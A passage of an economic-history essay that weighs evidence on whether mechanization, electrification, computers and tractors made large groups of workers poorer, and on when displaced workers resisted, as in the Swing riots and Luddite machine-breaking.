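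Brookings' *Are wages rising, falling, or stagnating?* lists 24 wage trends for Americans aged 25 to 54, which differ by starting year, price index, the sex of the workers and their place in the pay distribution. In the worst, the wage of men at the 20th percentile (who earn more than a fifth of men) has fallen by 13% since 1979. In the best, the 20th-percentile wage of men and women together has risen by 23% since 1990.

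### Which price index?

American researchers mostly choose between two official price indexes. The CPI-U-RS is the consumer price index, recalculated for past years using current methods, and covers households' out-of-pocket spending. The PCE index, from the national accounts, also covers what employers and governments buy for households, above all health care. It usually shows lower inflation. *Quick Thoughts on Wage Stagnation*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, attributes this mainly to the PCE index allowing for people switching to goods whose prices have risen less. If beef doubles in price and families eat more chicken, an index with a fixed shopping basket overstates the rise in their cost of living. Those who prefer the CPI-U-RS reply that the PCE index is too broad for judging wages, because insurers pay most medical bills.

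Annual inflation is about 0.3 percentage points higher under the CPI-U-RS than under the PCE index, and the gap adds up over decades. *Wage growth is slow regardless of which deflator is used*, a chart from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the trade unions, shows the real median hourly wage rising by 15.1% between 1979 and 2019 under the CPI-U-RS and by 28.8% under the PCE index.

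Some economists think that even the PCE index overstates inflation, partly because it doesn't fully account for new and better goods. When a new television model is better and more expensive than the one it replaces, statisticians have to judge how much of the price difference reflects quality. Entirely new goods are even harder to account for. Nobody could buy a smartphone in 1980, and once smartphones enter the index, it tracks changes in their price but leaves out what people gained from being able to buy one at all.

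*Don't Choose Your Own Adventure* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, estimates that the PCE index overstates inflation by about 0.4 percentage points a year in total. It finds that a corrected index matches surveys asking people whether they are better off than their parents were at the same age more closely than other indexes do. This is indirect evidence, because people may be comparing houses or job security as much as purchasing power. A single correction also probably doesn't suit everyone. Poorer households spend a larger share of their money on rent and food, which have improved less than electronics. Some new goods have also become necessities, such as internet access, which many people now need to apply for a job.

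Workers without a high-school degree illustrate how much this matters. EPI's *Cumulative percent change in inflation-adjusted median hourly wages for all workers* gives the median wage for five education groups. Assuming EPI used the CPI-U-RS, its customary index at the time, the table converts these figures to the PCE index and then lowers inflation by another 0.4 percentage points a year. The two groups with college degrees gained on every measure, so only the last row includes them.

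| Change in median real wage | 1979–1996, CPI-U-RS | 1979–1996, PCE | 1979–1996, PCE less 0.4 points | 1979–2017, CPI-U-RS | 1979–2017, PCE | 1979–2017, PCE less 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school degree | −25% | −23% | −17% | −10% | 0% | +17% |
| High-school degree | −11% | −8% | −2% | −3% | +8% | +26% |
| Some college | −6% | −3% | +4% | −1% | +10% | +28% |
| Groups that lost, out of five | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

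Whether any group was poorer in 2017 than in 1979 depends on the choice of index. The choice matters much less for 1996, because the losses of workers without a high-school degree were already large and the indexes had not had long to diverge.

The result also depends on the end year. Under the PCE index, the wage of workers without a high-school degree was still 6% below its 1979 level in 2016 but was back at that level in 2017. Survey noise probably explains part of such a large one-year jump, so the estimate of exactly zero change between 1979 and 2017 deserves little weight. Wages at the bottom then grew unusually fast. According to EPI's *State of Working America Wages 2024*, the real wage at the 10th percentile rose 15.3% between 2019 and 2024. EPI's *Wages for select demographic groups, 1979, 2019, and 2024* reports that men's median wage was 11% higher in 2024 than in 1979, and that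 the median for workers without a four-year degree was 10% higher.

If inflation was 0.4 points a year lower than in the index that Acemoglu and Restrepo used, the 6.5% fall in real wages for men without a college degree becomes a rise of about 8%. Their estimate that automation lowered these men's wages by 8% hardly changes, because it compares wages with and without automation in the same year. These men would then be counterfactual losers but not absolute losers. Computers made many of the new goods possible, so counting those goods would also shrink the loss that computers as a whole caused, though nobody knows by how much.

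### Wages, benefits, taxes and transfers

American employers provide a growing share of compensation as health insurance and pensions, which wage figures leave out. Using its corrected price index, AEI finds that the median pay of men who worked all year rose by 40% between 1973 and 2023, or by 47% including benefits. Counting benefits therefore raises men's 2023 pay by about 5% relative to 1973. If men without a college degree gained as much from benefits, their 6.5% wage loss would shrink to about 2%.

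They may not have gained as much. AEI's calculation assumes that every employee has the same ratio of benefits to wages. Earlier tests supported this for low-paid workers in general, but it is less likely to hold for people who lost good jobs. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers*, a research review from another Washington think tank, reports that displaced workers move to jobs with fewer employer-provided benefits than similar workers have.

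Taxes make a smaller difference. AEI's figures show that between 1979 and 2023, median compensation for men working all year rose by 33% before taxes and 38% after taxes. For women, it rose by 96% both before and after taxes.

Household income after taxes and transfers comes closer to welfare than wages do, because it includes what other family members earn and what the government provides. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), which uses the PCE index, reports that average income rose in every fifth of households between 1979 and 2022, both before and after taxes and transfers, so no income group lost in absolute terms. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, income after taxes and transfers doubled in the lowest fifth, rose by about 65% in the middle three and rose by 144% in the highest.

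Much of the gain at the bottom came as health care. In the Congressional Budget Office data, Medicaid and CHIP, the public insurance programmes for people with low incomes and for children, grew from 9% of the lowest fifth's income before transfers in 1979 to 48% in 2022. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns on the federal budget, reports that this income averaged $26,200 in 2022, up 57% since 1982, which implies about $16,700 in 1982. Public health spending per household therefore rose from roughly $1,500 to $12,600. That increase is larger than the rise in the households' income before transfers, even though that income includes Social Security and Medicare. Health insurance is worth a lot to someone who falls ill, but a family cannot pay the rent with it, so its cost to the government probably overstates its value to many recipients.

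Household income has other weaknesses as a measure of who lost from computers. Part of its growth came from women entering paid work. A family with a second earner has more money but less time outside work, like the British labourers who worked more days a year. An average for a fifth of all households can also hide differences within that fifth. Several of the programmes that grew, including CHIP and the child tax credit, help families with children, so a man who lived alone and lost a factory job would have received little from them.

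### The same label, different people

AEI points out that comparing young adults without a high-school education in 1970 with those today means comparing roughly the least-skilled 25% with the least-skilled 5%. This makes wage growth for the least skilled look worse than it would if the same share of young adults were compared in both years.

Suppose that the workers who didn't finish high school are the lowest-paid quarter, and that their pay is spread evenly between $10 and $20 an hour. A generation later, pay at every point in the ranking has not changed, but only the lowest-paid 5% of workers didn't finish high school. They earn between $10 and $12, so the average for this group has fallen from $15 to $11, or by 27%.

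The same effect distorts the average for high-school graduates. The people who now finish high school earn more than those who still don't, but less than most earlier graduates, so their move lowers both averages. The Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019* found that real wages fell at the top, middle and bottom of the distribution for workers with a high-school diploma or less. This would be strong evidence of losses if the group had kept the same members, but if its better-paid members were leaving, we would expect wages at the top to fall even if no individual's pay did.

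The group has also become small. According to *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, 4.1 million men aged 25 and over without a high-school diploma worked full time in 2025, about 2.4% of the American workforce.

Other changes in who works make wage growth look stronger than it was. In AEI's figures, adjusted for inflation with the PCE index, the median earnings of men with any earnings rose by 20% between 1973 and 2023 among those aged 15 and over, but by only 5% among those aged 25 to 54. Fewer teenagers now work, which raises the median without raising anyone's pay. If men aged 25 to 54 who earned nothing are included, the 5% rise becomes a 3% fall.

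Comparing education groups probably makes pay trends look worse than they were, because schooling expanded so much. A common remedy is to follow a fixed percentile of the whole pay distribution, which is not defined by education. Men at the 20th percentile did poorly by this measure, but the 13% fall that Brookings reports shrinks to about 3% when the PCE index is used to adjust for inflation.

### Following the same workers

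Tracking individuals avoids the composition problem. The best such study for the computer era, by Edin and colleagues, found career losses of 2–5% for Swedish workers in shrinking occupations and 8–11% for the lowest-paid third of them. In 1985, 13% of Swedish employees worked in occupations that later shrank sharply, and 8% worked in occupations where the decline was linked to technology. The lowest-paid third of workers in shrinking occupations were therefore only about 4% of employees, just under the threshold for a large group.

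The lowest-paid lost the most, which is surprising. If workers could change jobs without difficulty, word processors should hurt the best typists more than the worst, because the best would give up an unusually good wage while the worst could earn nearly as much by becoming cashiers. Edin and colleagues explain their result by supposing that people who would do well in a new occupation also find work there faster. The worst typists would then have trouble getting hired as cashiers and lose pay while they search. The data fit this explanation, because time in unemployment accounted for about a third of the employment that workers in shrinking occupations lost, and retraining for just under a tenth. Middle-aged workers also retired slightly earlier.

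Even the lowest-paid third probably did not become poorer. If similar workers' real wages grew at the Swedish median rate of 1.8% a year, they averaged about 31% above their 1985 level over the following 28 years. Someone who earned 11% less than those workers would still have averaged about 16% above it. Low-paid workers' wages may have grown more slowly than the median, but somewhat slower growth would still have left this group above its 1985 level.

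The nearest American equivalent is a note by the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. They used government surveys that followed more than 20,000 people in two cohorts, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most and tracked the people who lost jobs in them.

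In the ten years after losing a job, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost one, and 5 points less than those of people who had lost jobs in other occupations. So about half of the gap is associated with losing any job, and the rest with losing one in an occupation that technology was shrinking. These workers also took about a month longer to find work and often moved into more routine jobs. Young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others.

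Those who entered vocational or technical training within three years had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. People who enrol in training may be more determined or have better prospects than those who don't, so training may explain only part of these differences.

Most of these figures are relative, so the displaced workers became poorer over the decade only if the real earnings of people who never lost a job grew by less than about 10%. One result compares workers' pay with their own previous pay. Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) quotes the note as finding that workers from technology-disrupted occupations took a real pay cut of more than 3% when they found new work. The cut was negligible for workers from other occupations.

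Neither study can measure the total effect of computers because of the missing intercept problem. The Goldman Sachs study also covers only people who lost their jobs, while the Swedish study includes everyone who started in a shrinking occupation. This helps explain why the average loss in the Swedish study is so small.

Losses from mass layoffs are much larger. Equitable Growth reports that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s initially earned 30% less than workers who kept theirs, and still earned 20% less after 15 to 20 years. These layoffs had many causes, including a deep recession, so the losses show how bad sudden job loss can be but don't isolate the effect of computers.

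### Work, health and status

Income figures measure only part of what people lose when they lose a job. Equitable Growth's review found that displaced workers later hold jobs with lower status and less authority than similar workers. In the Goldman Sachs study, people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, mostly because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

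Losing a job can harm health for decades. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that long-serving Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s were 50–100% more likely to die than expected in the following year, and 10–15% more likely even twenty years later. This is strong evidence that losing a good job can shorten a life, though most of those men did not lose their jobs to computers. Anne Case and Angus Deaton found in 2015 that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had risen since 1999, mostly among those without any college education. Opioids caused many of these deaths, and it is unknown how much computers contributed by reducing work.

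Computers also improved some jobs. Robots took over welding and painting, which are hard on the body, so the remaining factory workers may have safer work. No index combines these changes with pay. Workers who kept their jobs could be better or worse off overall, but nearly all the non-income evidence suggests that those who lost their jobs suffered more than their lost earnings indicate.

### Which losses survive every reasonable measure?

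The wage loss of the least-educated American workers in the 1980s and 1990s appears under every price index. Even if the PCE index overstates inflation by 0.4 points a year, their median wage in 1996 was 17% below its 1979 level, and it did not recover until about 2002. Adding 5% for benefits would still leave a loss of about 13%. About a quarter of young adults around 1970 had not finished high school, so this was a large group.

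Changes in which young men had little schooling could explain part of the fall in their pay, but probably not all of it. AEI's figures for men under 35 who worked all year don't depend on education categories, and they show that median pay fell between 1973 and 1989 even with the price index most favourable to workers. Less-educated workers did worse than others in the 1980s, so young men with little schooling very probably lost more than the median young man. Their families' incomes may not have fallen as much, because more of their wives worked and transfers grew.

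Computers cannot explain all of this loss. Men's pay was lowest in 1983, after a deep recession and before most offices had computers. The large baby-boom generation was also competing for entry-level jobs. Young men's pay later recovered, rising by about a third between 1989 and 2023.

The other robust losers are people who lost long-held jobs in bad times. American workers displaced between 2008 and 2010 still earned 15% less five years later than they had before, according to Equitable Growth. The dispute over inflation matters little over so short a period, because lowering the inflation estimate by 0.7 points a year would reduce the loss only to about 12%. These workers lost their jobs for many reasons, and nobody has counted how many lost them to computers.

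## How often have large groups become poorer?

British mechanization left at least one large group poorer for ten years or more, and computers probably did the same in the United States. Researchers have found no such group for electrification, and none of the three technologies made the average worker poorer. That makes two cases out of three, but three cases are too few to support a precise rate, and two of them are debatable.

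The table sets out the best-documented groups.

| Group | Share when the technology arrived | Size and length of the loss | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hand spinners | 8% of the population | Nearly all spinning work; other work for women still scarce in the 1830s | Own past, and no machines | Good on lost work, poor on incomes |
| British cotton handloom weavers | About 4% of the workforce, or 5% with assistants | Real earnings down about three-quarters from the 1806 peak, until the trade had almost vanished by 1850 | Own past | Good on earnings, mixed on the cause before 1815 |
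| American telephone operators | About 0.5% of the nonfarm workforce | About 8 in 100 out of work or in a lower-paying occupation up to ten years later | Similar women in towns without dialling | Strong |
| American workers without a high-school degree | About a quarter of young adults around 1970 | Median wage 17–25% lower in 1996 than in 1979; no recovery before about 2002 | Own past, though the members changed | Strong on wages, weaker on the cause |
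| American men without a college degree | Far above 5% | Wages 8% lower by 2016 because of automation; down 6.5% or up 8% since 1980, depending on the price index | No automation, and own past | Moderate |
| Swedish workers in occupations that later shrank | 13% of employees | Earnings 2–5% lower over 28 years | Similar workers elsewhere | Strong, but probably no absolute loss |

The evidence is strongest for the operators and the Swedish workers, because researchers could follow individuals. Those groups were either small or lost little.

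### Turning the cases into a rate

Under a loose definition, a technology counts if it made workers in any occupation poorer. All three technologies meet this definition, though electrification does so only if it includes the automatic telephone exchange, or if one counts the concrete workers who lost their jobs in the Depression. Mechanization ruined the weavers, automatic exchanges put some telephone operators out of work, and Americans who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking usually took a pay cut in their next job.

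A stricter definition counts only technologies that left a large group, at least 5% of the workforce or population, poorer for ten years or more. Mechanization and computers both qualify. No technology meets the strictest definition, which requires that the average worker became poorer.

The simplest way to get a probability from such a tally is the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that every new technology has the same unknown chance p of doing this kind of harm, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before we look at any cases. After s harmful cases out of n, the weight on each value of p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The average of p under those weights, which is the probability that the next case will be harmful, is

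**(s + 1) / (n + 2)**

The last column of the table shows the range that contains the middle 90% of the weight.

| Who became poorer? | Cases out of three | Estimated chance for the next technology | 90% range for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in some occupation | 3 | 0.8 | 0.47–0.99 |
| A large group, for ten years or more | 2 | 0.6 | 0.25–0.90 |
| The average worker | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01–0.53 |

If computers did not cause the fall in American wages, only one technology made a large group poorer, and the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.4, with a range of 0.10 to 0.75.

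### Why the numbers are weak

The rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the real ones, one harmful and one harmless. With three real cases, the imaginary ones make up two-fifths of the evidence. The rule also uses only the tally, and so leaves out the fact that a technology that spreads across the economy affects hundreds of occupations. The chance that at least one of them suffers must be close to 1, well above 0.8.

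It is also unclear which cases belong in the tally. Spinning machines served a single industry and the first spinning mills ran on water, so a strict list of general purpose technologies would include steam power but leave out the machines that ruined the hand spinners. A longer list might include railways and the internal combustion engine. Schneider and Vipond suggest that the First Industrial Revolution may be the only real precedent for advanced automation, because of its scale and because its inventors set out to replace workers. They think that early digital technologies mostly helped workers, which is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates. If they are right, the only relevant case was harmful and the rule gives 0.67, but a single case is very little evidence.

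The estimate also depends on what counts as a case. Computers spread through both Sweden and the United States, but the least-educated workers became poorer only in the United States. Counting each country's experience separately gives five well-studied cases: mechanization in Britain, and electrification and computers in both the United States and Sweden. Two of the five were harmful, which gives an estimate of 0.43.

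Those five cases are not independent, though. They come from three rich countries, two of which appear twice, and a country's unions, schools and growth rate affect what every technology does to its workers. The technologies are also linked, since computers needed an electricity grid. The rule assumes the cases are independent, so its ranges are too narrow.

Historians also did not pick these cases at random. Suppose ten technologies spread across the economy and three of them made a large group poorer. If historians closely studied 80% of the harmful ones, because hardship led to petitions, riots and parliamentary inquiries, but only 30% of the harmless ones, their sample would contain on average 2.4 harmful cases and 2.1 harmless ones. The harmful share of the sample would be 53%, compared with a true share of 30%.

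Selection can also hide harm. The weavers became famous partly because they petitioned Parliament. There were more hand spinners, but they were women working at home, and Schneider and Vipond trace how historians overlooked them. In 1926 J. H. Clapham claimed, without giving evidence, that other rural work had replaced spinning. Later writers on living standards mostly looked at men's unemployment, and recent indexes of British well-being leave unemployment out because no national figures exist. Some technologies may look harmless only because nobody has checked for harm.

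### American farm machinery

American farming is another case with good enough data to test the tally. More than 30% of working-age men in the United States worked in farming in 1910, a much larger share of the country than ever spun yarn in Britain. Tractors and larger implements then spread quickly, and two economists have used linked census records to follow the people already on the farms.

French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, compared similar farm workers in counties more and less suited to tractors, which were hard to use on rugged land. In 1900, before tractors, farm workers in rugged counties produced about as much as those in flat ones, but by 1920 they produced much less. Ruggedness had no effect on how often people outside farming changed occupation, which suggests that the comparison isn't picking up some other difference between flat and rugged counties.

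In counties that got more machinery, more farm workers left agriculture, and they tended to enter worse-paid occupations than people leaving farming usually did. Farmers mostly stayed, and output per worker in these counties rose. Farmers' children from these counties earned more as adults outside farming, while the children of wage workers who had left the land earned less than their peers.

French then used these estimates in a model of the whole economy. In the model, mechanization lowered the lifetime welfare of 16% of workers. Their combined loss equalled 11% of the total gain, so the gain could in principle have compensated them several times over.

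Early mass-produced tractors sat too low to drive over growing corn or potatoes, so they spread first where farmers grew wheat and hay. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, used the crops each Midwestern county grew in 1910 to predict how many tractors it would later have, then followed men from the 1910 census to those of 1930 and 1940.

Men who worked in farming in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930 if their county was suited to tractors. Most of the difference came from men who had left the labour force, and the effect was smaller by 1940. Boys who had grown up on farms in the same counties were more likely than others to be farming in 1930. By 1940 they had lower wages and were less likely to have attended high school, but they had more non-wage income, so Eisner considers the effect on their welfare ambiguous.

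Both studies find that some incumbent workers lost out, but it is unclear how badly. If tractors made his farm more profitable, a man who was 45 in 1910 might have retired by 1930 because he could afford to, and Eisner would count him among the men without work. Counties suited to early tractors also differed from other counties before tractors arrived. Eisner controls for the recorded differences, but there may have been others.

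Neither study establishes an absolute loss, because the census has no wages for 1910 to compare with later pay. French's 16% are losers relative to a counterfactual, so some of them may still have been better off than before. The evidence is also thinnest for the South, which Eisner leaves out and where the losses may have been largest. Mechanical pickers ended the hand harvesting of cotton there after the Second World War, and millions of workers left the fields.

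Tractors did not cause most of the decline in farm work either. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year compared with horses. At 2,000 hours per worker, that equals 1.72 million workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Harvesting machines accounted for some of the rest, and many people left farming for better jobs.

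Tractors may also have hurt farmers who kept their farms. American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres in 1915, but from only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food for people. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra supply almost surely lowered crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm crises between the wars. Lower prices hit farmers in every county, so researchers cannot detect the loss by comparing counties.

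If the tractor counts as a harmful case, three of the four technologies made a large group poorer and the rule gives 0.67. If it does not count, because nobody has shown an absolute loss, the total is two of four and the rule gives 0.5. One more well-studied case would change the estimate by at most 0.1 either way, and the uncertainty about what happened to these workers matters more than the formula.

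### What the systematic reviews measure

Another way to reduce selection bias is to gather every study that meets fixed criteria. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2023) did this in *Technology and jobs*, collecting 127 studies of rich countries since the 1980s and sorting the results by effect.

| Effect of technology | Studies reporting on it | Share that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replaced workers | 103 | 67% |
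| Technology created new jobs | 79 | 81% |
| Higher incomes or lower prices raised demand | 33 | 70% |

Of the 89 studies that estimated the net effect on employment, 29% found a gain and 18% a loss. Another 35% found that the effect depended on the technology or the workers, and the remaining 18% found little or no clear effect. Hötte and colleagues conclude that new jobs usually more than make up for lost ones, and that widespread fear of technological unemployment therefore has no empirical basis.

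The counts support a weaker conclusion. Studies that looked for job creation found it somewhat more often than studies that looked for job losses found losses, but a study that finds a thousand new jobs counts as much as one that finds a million lost ones. The 29% against 18% is better evidence, though more than half of the studies are in neither group. Hötte and colleagues are cautious about claiming a positive net effect.

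The counts are also weak evidence about who became poorer. A study could count as evidence of replacement if technology raised the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers, which can happen without anyone losing a job. Most of the studies measure employment, so a welder who becomes a security guard at two-thirds of the pay would not show up as a loss. Hötte and colleagues do conclude that technology has harmed low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers, which fits the American wage evidence. But their review covers studies since the 1980s, so it adds detail about the computer era, which is one of the three cases, but does not add a new case.

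Jayes and Benjamin Schneider reviewed the history of technologies that spread before 1980. They searched four databases and 36 journals, screened 3,087 results and kept 114 sources, 71 of which contained quantitative evidence. That evidence is strongest for farm machinery and for clerical jobs such as telephone operating. Losses were largest for less-skilled workers and in places with few other jobs.

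This review cannot supply a base rate either, because Jayes and Schneider searched for cases of displacement, which doesn't show how often displacement failed to occur. The review is mainly useful for showing how much remains uncounted. Musicians lost work to player pianos, and shepherds in Australia and South Africa lost it to fences, but nobody has measured how many or how much poorer they became. These groups were probably small, but the review also lists domestic servants, who were a large group. It covers only sources in English, most of which concern North America and Western Europe.

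### Two readings of the same history

Optimists point to the absence of lasting mass unemployment. The Economist reported in 2026 that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, while unemployment generally stayed modest. *False Alarmism* (2017), a report by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, uses changes in US occupations since 1850 to argue that labour-market disruption is at a record low. It counts about six technology-related jobs created for every ten lost between 2010 and 2015, the best ratio since the 1950s.

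Pessimists point to specific groups whose losses lasted for decades. Schneider and Vipond dispute the view, held by economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, that the Industrial Revolution caused little sustained job loss. They cite hand spinners and telephone operators as evidence that losing a trade to a machine can do lasting harm to workers and their families.

Both readings can be true. Most of the growth in British employment came from a growing population, and that growth is compatible with spinners' granddaughters finding no paid work in 1834. A country can also have fairly low unemployment and falling wages for its lowest-paid workers, as the United States did in the late 1980s. The optimists' evidence bears on whether the economy runs out of jobs, but it cannot show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones, or what those jobs paid.

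The readings conflict on some facts. According to The Economist, the mix of occupations in Britain changed little until the 1850s. But hand spinning employed 8% of the population in 1770 and had disappeared by 1834, so The Economist's claim can be right only if the figures leave out much of the part-time work that women did at home. The Economist also notes that wages grew no more slowly during Engels' pause than in the half-century before it. That is a fair reason to doubt that machines held back the average wage, but it does not apply to the weavers, whose wages fell while the average rose.

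Economists agree more about technological unemployment than the public debate suggests. Küsters and Schneider read all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that mention it, and found a consensus that new technology can cause unemployment.

The remaining empirical disagreement is about how quickly displaced workers find comparable work. This has varied widely. Most Swedes in shrinking occupations after 1985 found other work with small losses, while many English villages that had lost their spinning work still had little other work for women two generations later.

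## Do people resist when they become poorer or when they fall behind?

Both kinds of loss have led people to act, but in different ways. The English farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 had lost work their families depended on. The people who have turned to right-wing populist parties in recent decades have mostly kept their jobs, and seem to be reacting to worse prospects or lower standing. Few of these voters set out to stop a technology, so their votes are weaker evidence about resistance than the 1830 riots.

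### The Swing riots

Farm labourers used to thresh grain by hand in winter, beating it with flails to loosen it from the husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Threshing machines spread faster after 1810, and on average a worker with a horse-powered machine could thresh five times as much as before. If labourers earned a third of their yearly income in winter, losing all the threshing would have cut the year's total by up to a sixth.

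The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. They were named after "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. But labourers had other grievances that year, including a poor harvest and an overstretched system of poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the unrest. Historians therefore disagreed about how much the machines contributed to the riots.

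Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this with data on 9,674 parishes. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, such as notices of farm sales, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect, or something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to isolate the effect. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, which held water and was hard to work. Parishes on heavy soil resembled the others in population density, spending on poor relief,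 the share of people working in agriculture and earlier unrest.

A parish entirely on heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.5 riots per machine.

This figure is too high to take literally, mainly because the records leave out most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

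The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. A bad harvest might have hurt labourers more in wheat-growing parishes even without the machines. The similarity in earlier unrest is only mildly reassuring, because newspapers reported so few incidents before 1830. The study is good evidence that threshing machines caused many of the riots, but its exact estimate of riots per machine deserves little weight.

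### Other work and common land

Labourers who could find other work rioted less. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes at 74 kilometres from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The relationship between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. They think labourers in the nearer half could leave for the towns instead of rioting.

By contrast, machines were associated with many more riots in districts where landowners had enclosed more land. Enclosure took into private use the common land where many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time. They relied on simple correlations instead, and remote or heavily enclosed parishes may have differed from the rest in other ways.

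The labourers were probably both absolute and relative losers, since threshing machines cut their winter earnings and raised landowners' profits. But riots were less common near factory work, which fits absolute loss better. Landowners gained from the machines both near Manchester and in remote parishes, so labourers in both places fell behind their employers. If falling behind had been enough to make them riot, nearby factory work should have made little difference. It mattered because it let labourers replace the income they had lost.

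The size of the loss is less clear. Winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, and summer unemployment was no different. Unemployment figures leave out people who worked fewer days or for less pay, so labourers probably lost more than the two-point difference implies, though most may still have lost well under half a winter's income.

### Why some losers fought and others did not

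The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and north between 1811 and 1813. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) reports that the government sent 12,000 troops against them, a larger army than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. The Luddites included handloom weavers, whose pay had begun to fall well before power looms were common. The weavers were right to fear the power loom, but people losing income can also attack a machine that has not yet done them much harm.

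Hand spinners lost more than the Luddites did, and there were far more of them, but they left little record of organized resistance. In 1779 crowds rioted against machinery in Lancashire, where it had spread fastest, but nothing on the scale of the Swing riots followed in the hundreds of villages that lost their spinning work.

Several differences probably explain why spinners resisted less than threshing labourers. Spinners worked alone at home, usually part-time, and spinning disappeared from different villages at different times over several decades. A threshing machine stood in a local farmer's barn, where angry labourers could reach it, while the machines that replaced a village's spinners might be in another county. Most spinners also had no trade organization or vote. The records may understate their resistance, since historians overlooked the spinners' loss of work for so long.

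Spinners' families may have protested later. By 1830, the households that threshing machines threatened had often already lost their income from spinning. If losing common land made labourers more willing to riot, losing spinning work could have had the same effect.

Sweden shows that a new technology can also lead to conflict by strengthening workers' bargaining position. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, in *More Power to the People* (2021), studied strikes in 2,470 parishes, 192 of which gained electricity from the line between the Trollhättan and Älvkarleby power stations. Before the line arrived, these parishes had about as many strikes as the rest. Afterwards, strikes rose by about 11% on the paper's measure, which adds one to each parish's count because most parishes had no strikes. The percentage rise in actual strikes was therefore larger.

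Most of the extra strikes were for higher pay, which rose by 10%. Strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by 3%, but they had been rare, so relative to their usual level they rose at least as much as strikes for higher pay. When Molinder and colleagues leave out the parishes closest to the power stations, the increase in these defensive strikes shrinks to about 2% and is no longer clearly different from zero. The evidence that strikers were mainly asking for more is therefore a little weaker than it first appears.

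The evidence that they were not fighting electricity is much stronger. Swedish workers went on strike more than 5,600 times between 1891 and 1920, and Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes that openly aimed to block a new technology. A strike for higher pay does not count as resistance to technology here. Workers wanted a share of the gains, and the new industries needed them badly enough for a strike to work.

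Swedish farm labourers are the clearest comparison with 1830. Electric motors threshed grain and replaced hired labourers, especially on large estates, but strikes on farms did not rise significantly. The labour force in the connected parishes grew by about 11%, so labourers who lost winter work could often find other work. Farm labourers were also hard to organize and had no lasting national union until 1918.

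A strike works by withholding labour that employers need, so it does little for workers who are about to be replaced by machines. These workers have to riot, petition or vote instead. Counting strikes therefore understates how many Swedes were unhappy about electrification, but there is no sign of large protests in other forms.

### Did resistance slow the machines?

Frey and colleagues think the state was the main reason the Luddites did not stop mechanization. The British government considered machinery vital to the country's trade position and took an increasingly harsh view of attempts to hinder it. Earlier rulers had often banned labour-saving machines because they feared unrest. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has suggested that Britain's refusal to ban them helps explain why it industrialized first. This is plausible but hard to test, since Britain differed from its neighbours in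 many other ways.

The army ended the Swing riots as well, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death. Still, the fear of riots may have discouraged some farmers from using machines. Caprettini and Voth cite a report of an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers to employ that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of ploughing. Their data on machines stop in 1830, so they cannot show whether farmers bought fewer machines after the riots.

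The riots had a clearer effect on politics. Caprettini and Voth credit them with bringing about a period of reform, citing work by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck on the Reform Act of 1832. The act gave more men the vote, though not the labourers who had rioted.

These cases suggest that losers could disrupt a technology locally but could not stop it while the state backed its owners. Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to vote. That cannot be tested, but workers in rich democracies can now vote, so their response to recent automation is more relevant to future technologies than these earlier cases.

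### Voters who kept their jobs

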